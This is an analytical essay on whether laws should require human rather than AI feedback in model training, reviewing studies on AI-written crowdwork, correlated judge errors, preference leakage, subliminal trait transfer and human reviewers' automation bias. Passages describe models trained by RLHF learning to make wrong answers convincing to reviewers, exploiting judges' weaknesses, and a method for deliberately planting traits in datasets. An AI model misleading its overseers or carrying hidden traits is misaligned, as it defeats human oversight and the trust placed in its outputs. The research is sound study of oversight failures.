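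After removing duplicates, the researchers had 46 summaries from 44 workers. To identify the ones written with AI, they trained a classifier on human summaries from an earlier study and 320 summaries they generated with ChatGPT. The classifier was 99% accurate in tests on summaries excluded from its training. It flagged 21 of the 46 summaries, or 46%, as probably AI-written. When the researchers counted only summaries rated at least 98% likely to be AI-written, the number fell to 15, or 33%.

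The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which gave them a separate check. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries. The classifier labeled all five fully typed summaries as human. Pasting alone proves little, since many workers copied passages from the original abstract. But among 13 pasted summaries that had little text in common with the abstract, the classifier flagged ten at the stricter threshold.

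The sample was small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 31% to 61% for the higher estimate and from 20% to 45% for the lower. Both estimates also date from when ChatGPT was about six months old, so they can't be taken as the share in 2026. Models have become much better and cheaper since then, which makes it more tempting for workers to use them. But a company that supplies labels to AI developers may screen and monitor its workers more closely than an open marketplace does. The study shows that paying people for work doesn't guarantee that humans do it, but it can't establish how much of the supposedly human feedback in today's training datasets comes from models.

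Comparisons could be harder to police than summaries. A classifier can search the hundreds of characters in a pasted summary for signs of a model's style. A comparison may be just one click on answer A or answer B, and the click looks the same whether the worker compared the answers or asked a chatbot. Recording keystrokes would not help if the worker used a second device. A developer could insert questions with known answers, but those mainly catch careless workers, and someone who consults a good model would probably pass.

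A natural-persons clause could be counterproductive. It would increase demand for human comparisons, and labelling companies would have to hire quickly. If some of the new workers used chatbots, several AI graders the developer knew nothing about would replace the one it had chosen and tested. The developer could still certify in good faith that all its feedback came from natural persons.

### Who takes the blame

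A nominal reviewer may not improve the labels, but gives others someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this situation. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the company that built the system, even if the operator had little control over it.

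Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the idea to a 2018 accident in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian its software had failed to classify correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver was clearly inattentive, but Uber had assigned the driver to watch a mostly reliable machine for long periods, which people do poorly.

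Green describes a similar pattern in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The vendors blamed the officers who used the system. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief and the vendors had decided that officers would work with the system, and the chief had acknowledged that it was wrong 96% of the time.

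In AI training, the person in the crumple zone could be a contractor who approves 3,000 labels an hour because the labelling company sets that pace. If the finished assistant later gave dangerous advice, the developer could produce a log showing that the contractor approved the relevant examples. But the contractor would have had far less influence on the outcome than the people who set the pace, designed the screen and chose the grader.

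The law can reduce this risk by choosing whom to hold responsible. An earlier version of Arizona's bill, summarised in the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175*, would have made it unprofessional conduct for a clinician to deny a claim without an individual review, exposing the clinician to possible discipline. The House's summary of the version that became law does not list this provision. Htin would place the main duties on organisations. Those that deploy AI would have to design the reviewer's job around what people can do, and developers would have to show that their systems are robust.

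A nominal reviewer can also be useful in advertising. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare vague claims about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. They argue that laws such as the GDPR encourage such claims, since a company may avoid some of the rules by saying its system has a human role, without explaining what the person does. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't count how many companies do this.

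Wilson and colleagues make an exception for training, where people's feedback does change the system, but they add that "learning loops are not designed to provide oversight". A company could therefore say truthfully that it trained a model with human feedback and still mislead customers who took this to mean that someone had checked the model's behaviour. A legal requirement might make this worse by giving the company an official-sounding claim, such as "every label human-approved", to put on its website.

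### What a signature can prove

Supporters of a human-involvement clause can reply that even a token signature creates evidence. Journalists could report the 1.2-second average because Cigna tracked how many cases each of its doctors handled. Those records have also been important in the lawsuit that patients filed against Cigna in July 2023, alleging that PXDX, rather than doctors, had rejected their claims. Cigna answered that the decisions were the doctors' own because the doctors used the system.

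The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that Cigna could not read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court also found that the patients had adequately alleged a violation of California's physician-review law, since doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

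The ruling came early in the case, when the court had to assume that most of the allegations were true, so it doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. The court also found that PXDX had never reviewed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, and it dismissed part of the suit. Still, its reasoning supports reading the natural-persons clause to exclude people who merely confirm a model's choice. Token sign-off is more likely to satisfy the per-item clause, because that clause asks a person only to "approve" each item, and pressing a button is a form of approval. A court might still decide that approval implies some examination, but it would have less text to rely on.

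A named signer also gives investigators someone to question. By August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses under oath. But the process is slow. Under the schedule the two sides proposed, they would still be arguing in March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action. That is almost four years after the case began, long enough for an AI developer to train and retire several generations of models.

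There is some evidence that review requirements change what companies do. Before Cigna used PXDX, a nurse and a medical director typically handled each denial, which could cost a few hundred dollars. Former executives told PropublicA that Cigna therefore found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to review them. Review discouraged denials as long as it took real effort, but stopped doing so once doctors could sign in bulk. The physician who developed PXDX said that reviewing each rejection manually would require many more medical directors. Although this is a complaint about cost, it also implies that an enforced rule would change the company's behaviour.

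KFF describes a case in which the U.S. Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without assessing each one. The settlement created a fund to compensate patients. These examples show that companies respond to the cost of review and to legal action, but they don't show whether reviewers became more careful.

Some of the failures that critics blame on human-involvement clauses are failures of enforcement. California's law already required a clinician to make the decision, and the court readily found that pressing a button was not enough. If the patients' allegations are correct, the wording was adequate and regulators failed to notice the violation. By contrast, the wording of a rule against "solely" automated decisions is itself weak, because a company can comply literally by adding a person who does nothing. Regulators can still interpret such a rule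 more strictly. Green notes that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office says rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22. Legislators can also write tests that exclude token review from the start.

Enforcement would probably be harder in AI training than in health insurance. A patient whose claim Cigna rejects receives a letter and can appeal, and the patient's doctor may help. ProPublica reported figures cited by a House committee chair showing that patients in one group of Cigna plans appealed about a fifth of prior authorisation denials and won about 80% of those appeals. When a reviewer approves a bad training label, nobody is notified, and a person who later gets poor advice from the assistant could not trace it to that label. A regulator would therefore have to rely on inspections or whistleblowers.

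## The case for keeping people's own judgements in training

A legislator could accept that a natural-persons clause would be expensive and easy to evade, and still want the law to require human judgements, for three reasons. AI judges often make the same mistakes as the models they judge. One model can pass a trait to another through data that look harmless. The public may also be entitled to a say in what widely used models learn to value. The first two arguments are empirical, and researchers have tested both since 2025. The third is political and supports a different kind of rule.

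### Mistakes that models share

A second judge is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two AI judges compare 100 pairs of answers, and each picks the worse answer 20 times. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 68 pairs and both be wrong on about four, so the second judge will catch about 16 of the first judge's 20 mistakes. If they agree on 84 pairs instead, they must both be wrong on 12, and the second judge will catch only eight.

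Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity on this idea:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, that is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, while independent judges would score 0. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

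The researchers had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, but all remained statistically significant. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a larger Llama model, made by Meta, even though the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the same questions and the small Qwen model 41%.

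In training, a judge of this kind would reward some wrong answers because it would have made the same mistakes. Using a judge from another company helps less than a developer might expect, because models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared slightly more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with accuracy among 130 models, which suggests that the problem could grow as models improve. Both studies measured similarity with multiple-choice questions,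 and neither established why the errors converge.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

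effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges with a φ of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. As k grows, this number approaches 1/φ, so no number of similar judges would be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent ones. When the judges chose between two answers, as they do in AI feedback, the nine were equivalent to 1.99. Mixing model families made little difference, since the average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated grader.

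Kohli estimated that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on such tasks, about twice the figure for the nine models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because human opinion defined the right answer. If all nine had noticed something that most people missed, the study would have counted it as a shared mistake.

A person who knows the subject can notice a shared mistake by reading the labels. Someone who knows that bleach damages wool will see that the label on the rug question is wrong, whether one judge chose it or nine. The greater danger is that nobody reads the label, because a developer might reasonably send people only the comparisons on which its AI judges disagree, and would then miss every mistake the judges share. In Kohli's main experiment, the panel was wrong on 9.1% of the items on which it was unanimous, whereas independent judges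 would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

This evidence supports having people judge some items independently, including ones that look settled, but it doesn't show that AI feedback fails. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) found that AI feedback could improve a model even when the judge was an exact copy of it. A judge with the same blind spots can still recognise many bad answers, because spotting a mistake is often easier than avoiding it.

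### Judges that favour their relatives

Models used as judges also tend to favour models trained on their answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against one another.

The score measures how much each judge favours its own student. If GPT-4o preferred its own student in 60% of comparisons with Gemini's student, and Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student in only 40%, the score would be 20%. This pair of judges actually scored 23.6%. Scores were lower when the judge was less closely related to the source of the training data.

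| Relationship between the judge and the writer of the training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models in the same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

Preference leakage doesn't always occur, even when the judge and the writer are the same model. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 it was close to zero. It also depends heavily on how the student model learned. When the large models only chose between pairs of answers, as they do in AI feedback, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. Preference leakage is therefore mostly a problem for testing. If a company trains an assistant on one model's writing and has the same model evaluate it, the results will probably be too favourable.

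A person reading the labels one at a time would probably not notice the bias, because a preference for a tidy, well-formatted answer seems reasonable. The judges did no better than chance at recognising their students' answers, but a simple classifier correctly identified which of the three students wrote an answer in 82% of cases, so the training had left a recognisable style. Rewriting the answers to remove that style cut one score from 17.5% to 9.0%. A person would be much more likely to find the bias by comparing the judge's totals with those of an unrelated judge or with people's choices.

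### Traits that pass between models unnoticed

In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model produces data unrelated to one of its traits, and a "student" model trained on those data acquires the trait anyway. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In the basic experiment, they told a model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a properly formatted list and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy became more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal as its own. They also reported that a tendency towards misaligned behaviour could pass in a similar way.

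van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and extended it to politicians. One Qwen model named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers after training on ordinary numbers. After training on numbers from a teacher that had been told to love Trump, it named him in about 78%. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in a Ministral model from the French company Mistral.

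No one could find such a trait by reading the data. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, it did barely better than chance (0.53, where guessing scores 0.50). A shared mistake differs mainly in that a reviewer who knows the subject can catch it, as someone who knows about wool can reject the bleach answer.

The effect usually requires the teacher and the student to start from the same model, and it depends heavily on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computing resources by freezing the model's own weights and training a small addition to them. In one experiment, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%, but it never rose above 20% when the researchers tested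 the student with different background instructions from those used in training. When they trained all of the model's weights, the effect disappeared. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the effect is typically absent in full training, but strong under LoRA and other methods that limit how far a model can change.

#### Traits in labels and scores

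All of these students learned from text that the teacher wrote. In AI feedback, the student writes the answers and the judge only scores them or chooses between them, so there is much less opportunity for a hidden trait to pass from the judge to the student.

Some of an AI labeller's preferences can still pass to a model trained on its labels. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a neutral model write lists of numbers. A copy of that model, told to love a certain animal, then labelled one list in each set as better and another as worse. They trained one student model on these labels and another on the same labels reversed. When the target animal was the lion, the first student was more likely than the second to choose it on 96% of the test questions. The figure was 82% for cats. For pandas it was 52%, about what chance would produce.

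However, the researchers derived these labels by comparing the probabilities that a biased and a neutral judge assigned to each list, which is not how developers normally collect feedback. When the researchers instead asked the biased judge which list it preferred, the figures fell to 12% for lions, 0% for cats and 34% for pandas, so the trait did not transfer in the expected direction. A judge that had acquired its trait through training rather than an instruction had more influence, though not for cats.

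Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge model's preferences pass to a student model through the scores the judge gives during reinforcement learning. Of 46 usable combinations of model, animal and type of list, 17 showed a reliable shift towards the judge's preferred animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative odds of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the researchers detected a change in the student's answers in only two combinations. They found no reliable transfer when the judge was larger or came from another model family. When they repeated the experiment with judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the judge's preference affected the student's answers in four of 12 combinations.

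The same-model condition has at least one exception. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers can select comparisons that look unrelated to a trait and still pass the trait on to quite different models. The method scores each comparison by how strongly an instruction expressing the trait would shift a model's preference, and keeps those that score well. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but someone could do it deliberately to tamper with a dataset.

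#### What a ban on AI feedback would prevent

A natural-persons clause would be a poorly targeted remedy for hidden traits. It would stop a biased AI judge from influencing a model through its labels, where the measured effects are small, but developers could still train on stories and documents written by a model, where the effects are much larger. Requiring the judge to come from a different model family would prevent most of the accidental transfer that researchers have measured, without requiring more human labels.

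Such a rule would change current practice, because Claude ranks answers to produce training data for later Claude models. It would do little about shared mistakes, since models from different companies often make the same ones. A developer that also wanted protection from shared mistakes would need judgements that don't come from a language model. This is the strongest argument for human labels in this research, but it applies only if the labellers don't consult chatbots.

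### The public's claim to a say

Even a flawless AI judge would leave open who decides what counts as a good answer. A few companies have chosen the values of assistants that millions of people rely on, and some scholars think the public should take part in that choice.

The best-known attempt is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), in which researchers asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for how an AI model should behave and to vote on one another's proposals. The researchers then used the votes to select statements, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on the resulting constitution (*C3AI*, 2025). *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this model as performing as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and takes this as a sign that more democratic methods are possible.

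The experiment also shows some of the difficulties. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the process is a form of majority rule, so a principle that matters greatly to a minority may lose the vote. The researchers also had considerable influence, because they decided how to merge and reword the statements. *C3AI* notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained in this way follow each principle. The public's vote for a principle has little effect if the model mostly ignores it.

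Abiri makes a fuller theoretical case in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024). He argues that AI systems lack legitimacy when their rules come from private companies that serve a global market. A public constitution could reflect the values and history of a particular political community, so different countries might adopt quite different texts. It would also open the training of AI to public debate. Abiri thinks that AI can't exercise judgement the way people in a shared community do, but that public deliberation could partly make up for this.

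These arguments support public involvement in writing the principles, which is compatible with AI feedback. A natural-persons clause would do much less for the public, because it would give influence to the people a company hires as labellers. Such a group doesn't represent everyone the model affects, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged about their own 40 contractors. A constitution adopted after a public vote could give citizens more influence, even if a model then made every comparison.

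Abiri's point about judgement complicates this. Suppose the public votes for the principle that an assistant should respect family obligations, and a user asks for help writing an excuse to miss a cousin's wedding. The assistant could draft the excuse straight away or first encourage the user to go. The principle doesn't settle which response is better, and people from different communities might disagree. If a model makes the choice, its interpretation of the principle becomes the rule, and the people who voted may never find out. To have real control, the public would have to decide some of these cases itself as well as write the principles.

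### How well AI feedback matches human feedback

However, there is evidence that AI feedback often works as well as human feedback. In the classic comparison, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained models to summarise text and hold conversations, using human labels for some and AI labels for others, and then asked people to rate the results.

| Measure | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of a model trained only to imitate examples | 71% | 73% |
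| Helpful answers preferred to those of such a model | 63% | 64% |
| Answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

They also estimated that an AI label cost less than a tenth as much as a human one. The models were far weaker than current ones and the tasks were fairly easy, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue. It adds that AI feedback inherits many of the same concerns, and that much depends on how the judge's bias affects later training.

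AI labels have since become much cheaper. In the *Autorubric* run, each yes-or-no judgement cost about an eightieth of a cent. A person who earns $15 an hour and spends a minute on each judgement costs 25 cents, or about 2,000 times as much. (Most comparisons are harder than a yes-or-no check, though.)

Newer research is more mixed. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed about equally with annotations by AI and by people, 72.3% of the time on average, on a subject where people might be expected to have an advantage. But participants preferred the AI's writing style, which may have made its explanations more persuasive.

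In the most useful recent study for a legislator, people had a large advantage over AI, but only under certain conditions. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had people or AI models check existing comparisons and then trained reward models on the results. Checking by people raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for checking by AI alone, which may be noise.

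A second experiment compared three ways for annotators to work. The score rose by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they had AI-generated notes on the task and on what a good answer needed, and by 3.2 when they followed the full procedure, which included search engines and AI assistants. The rules forbade them to rely entirely on AI, and they remained responsible for the final choice.

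Most of the advantage therefore came from AI-assisted evaluation. A law that barred labellers from using AI tools, to keep their judgements purely human, might have eliminated most of the gain. Liu and colleagues also suggest that their AI judges may not have been good enough, and stronger judges might do better today.

The two comparisons are largely compatible. Lee and colleagues measured whether ordinary readers liked a trained model's answers on everyday tasks. Liu and colleagues used harder benchmarks that also covered factual accuracy, mathematics and code, where a labeller learns more by checking the facts or running the program than by reading quickly. AI feedback seems to be a good substitute for people's first impressions but a poorer one for this kind of checking.

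### Sending some comparisons to people

If human labels help more on some comparisons than on others, a developer could send people only the comparisons where they help most. Miranda, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Hybrid Preferences* in 2024. They collected about 10,000 comparisons, each labelled by both people and an AI model. They trained a second model to predict how well a reward model would perform with a given mix of human and AI labels, and chose the mix with the highest predicted performance.

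The resulting reward model did better than one trained only on human labels or only on AI labels. The method also worked in simulations on three other datasets. People helped most with prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complex. A plausible explanation is that the easiest comparisons don't need a person and the hardest are too difficult for a labeller to judge quickly.

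This result counts against requiring human labels for everything, because in that experiment an all-human dataset was worse and more expensive than a mixed one. It also counts against a fixed quota. A developer that had to use people for 20% of its labels could comply by giving them the easiest 20%, which would bring almost no improvement.

A large company could afford to have people label its comparisons. At 25 cents each, human labels for 200,000 comparisons would cost $50,000, and labels for a fifth of them would cost $10,000. Either sum is small next to the cost of training a leading model. It would cost much more to have experts spend an hour on each comparison, or to have people give the millions of scores that a grader gives during reinforcement learning. Choosing comparisons carefully would let a company use its experts' time on those where their judgement makes a difference.

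The developer still controls the choice. Miranda and colleagues selected the mixture that would do best on a benchmark, but a company could select the one that produced the most popular assistant. Neither goal guarantees that people will see the comparisons that matter most for safety. Liu and colleagues instead looked for comparisons similar to those their reward model had got wrong. This targets known weaknesses, but it can't find a type of mistake that no human label has yet exposed.

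### The judgements that are hardest to replace

Routine comparisons are the easiest to hand over to a model. For a question about bleach, for example, most people who know the subject would agree on which answer is better, and a good judge model can apply the same knowledge to thousands of similar questions for a few dollars.

People are harder to replace when the aim is to learn what they think, particularly where they disagree. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested whether a panel of 32 models could reproduce the spread of opinion among human labellers. If 60% of people chose one label and 30% another, the panel's votes should have split in the same way. The panel reproduced this spread only as well as between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people would, depending on the task. The researchers calculated that adding more models of the same kind would never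 raise that number above about four.

These tasks concerned the meaning of sentences, so they are only indirect evidence about moral or political questions, where replacing people's judgements with an AI's is harder to defend. An AI judge can sometimes be right about a sentence when most people are wrong. But if the question is what a community wants from its assistants, the developer is trying to find out people's own answers.

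Developers also need human judgements to test their AI judges. Li and colleagues, studying preference leakage, tried several ways to correct a judge that favoured models related to it. Asking it to be fair didn't help. Adjusting its scores using a separate set of examples cut the bias from 17.8 to 7.3 on their scale, but they could measure that improvement only because people had already labelled the test data. Human labels were also useful in Liu and colleagues' project, where showing AI judges similar examples that people had labelled improved the reward model by 0.9 points. About a million comparisons went through the stage that involved people, which then guided the automatic checking of tens of millions more.

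There may be a limit to how far the need for human labels can shrink. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when an AI judge evaluates a model at least as capable as itself, using the judge can't reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, even with the best statistical correction. A test that would require 1,000 human labels without the judge would still require at least 500 with it. Developers are often in this position because they use existing models to evaluate new and better ones.

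A few hundred or a few thousand trusted labels is very little compared with the size of a training run. Their quality matters far more than their number, because any mistake in them affects every AI judge the developer tests or corrects with them. If the labellers copied their answers from a chatbot, the developer would be comparing one model with another and might take their agreement as proof that both were right.

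## Whether human reviewers catch the errors of AI evaluators

Human labels can correct an AI judge only if the labelers notice its errors. Some reviewers approve everything without reading it, but a review requirement can also fail when reviewers are competent and try hard. In several experiments, competent, diligent people accepted a machine's mistakes or overruled its advice when it was better than their own judgement. They did better when they saw evidence instead of the machine's conclusion, and when they handled only the cases where the machine's confidence was low.

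### Automation bias and its measurement

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, is much older than language models. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that researchers have documented it in fields such as aviation, and that psychologists understand it mainly as a problem of attention. Tiredness, workload, training and screen design can all affect it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems or followed faulty prompts. Error rates reached about 55% even when the pilots had the information to catch the fault.

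People also make the opposite mistake of trusting an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate, a tendency called algorithm aversion.

The share of labels a reviewer approves says little about either tendency. Suppose an AI judge picks the better answer in 90 of 100 comparisons. A reviewer who approves every choice will be right 90% of the time without catching a single mistake. To measure automation bias, researchers need to know the right answers and must look separately at the items the AI got wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, used two measures:

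over-reliance = reviewers' error rate with AI help − their error rate without it, on items the AI got wrong

under-reliance = reviewers' error rate with AI help, on items the AI got right

Suppose reviewers working alone misjudge four of ten items that the AI got wrong, but misjudge seven after seeing the AI's choices. Over-reliance accounts for three of the seven errors. The other four come from the difficulty of the task, so hiding the AI's choices would not prevent them.

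### Professionals and a biased recommender

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory AI system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, to represent job performance, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict these results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out both characteristics.

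In the main experiment, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third saw recommendations from a fair model and a third saw them from a generic one. The researchers showed participants how much weight the model gave each characteristic, and told the generic group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

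Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one, so the warning had little visible effect. Professionals who worked alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic model, which also led participants to discriminate against Italians. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded in its summary that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

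Yet even when the model graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore concluded that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Both results can be true, because advice that people usually distrust can still shift thousands of decisions in one direction.

The payments make the experiment harder to compare with label review. Participants earned more when the applicants they chose performed well, and most would have earned more by always following either model. They therefore had a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice, and in interviews some said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The experiment tested whether people resist a bias they know about, not whether they can find a hidden mistake. Still, labellers could face a similar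 conflict if a developer paid them to choose the most helpful answer while the AI judge favoured answers that were helpful but unfair.

### When people make a good judge worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

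| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people usually did better with AI's help, but that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. When participants had to identify birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, whereas people who are bad at it overrule correct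 answers.

Per-item review may make labels worse on average if the AI judge is better than its reviewers and they can change any label. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence level did not reliably help.

The experiments predate current models, but the gap in ability that caused the losses has probably since widened on many tasks. A more important limit is that participants rarely had a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that participants received the correct answer after each case in only ten. The typical study was a single session of 30 cases with no practice.

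Learning the correct answers afterwards seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. When people saw explanations but not the correct answers, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they saw both, it did somewhat better (g = 0.30), although the uncertainty interval includes zero. No experiment varied only the feedback, so the difference could have another cause. The pattern is plausible, though, because a person who never learns which explanations were wrong has no way to tell a good one from a merely convincing one.

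People who review training labels usually aren't told whether they were right, which puts them at a disadvantage. A developer could change that by including items with known answers and showing reviewers how they did on them.

### Mistakes that training makes convincing

Reinforcement learning could make a reviewer's job harder, because an assistant rewarded for answers that look good to whoever scores them may learn to make wrong answers look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models that are now well out of date. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

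The reviewers were 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage or ten minutes to judge a program. They could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers paid them more for correct judgements and measured how often they approved wrong answers given before and after the reinforcement learning.

| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
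|---|---|---|
| Passages, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy. Reviewers put at least as much effort into checking the trained models' work. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, and wrote slightly more tests for them. But those programs were harder to read, and faulty ones could pass every test a reviewer wrote.

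Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so the model being trained could learn only to sound right. About a third of the programming problems had also lost part of their text. When the researchers gave both models the full text and made some other changes, including a switch to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. They reran only the set-up with the general reward model.

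Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on people's approval can reward a model for misleading them. But the original experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models mislead people to any great extent. It remains useful evidence about reviewers, because the re-examination did not repeat or challenge the part that tested them. Reviewers who had three minutes to check a wrong answer backed by a polished argument approved it about two-thirds of the time.

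The same incentive exists when the score comes from an AI judge. If an assistant learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, some of the resulting answers would probably look good to people too. Wen and colleagues warned that developers who read a few examples to check on a model could also be misled.

### Reviewing the work of newer AI agents

Studies from 2026 suggest that people still miss errors when nothing looks wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tracked the eye movements, physiological signals and actions of 36 participants as they completed programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes faulty with no outward sign. Many participants were highly confident while missing the hidden faults. They ran generic checks that could not expose them, and some saw evidence of a fault but misread it.

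A better interface may not solve this problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. When participants saw a detailed list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors with large consequences. With a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A developer that judged its review process by speed or reviewers' confidence would have counted the new interface as a success.

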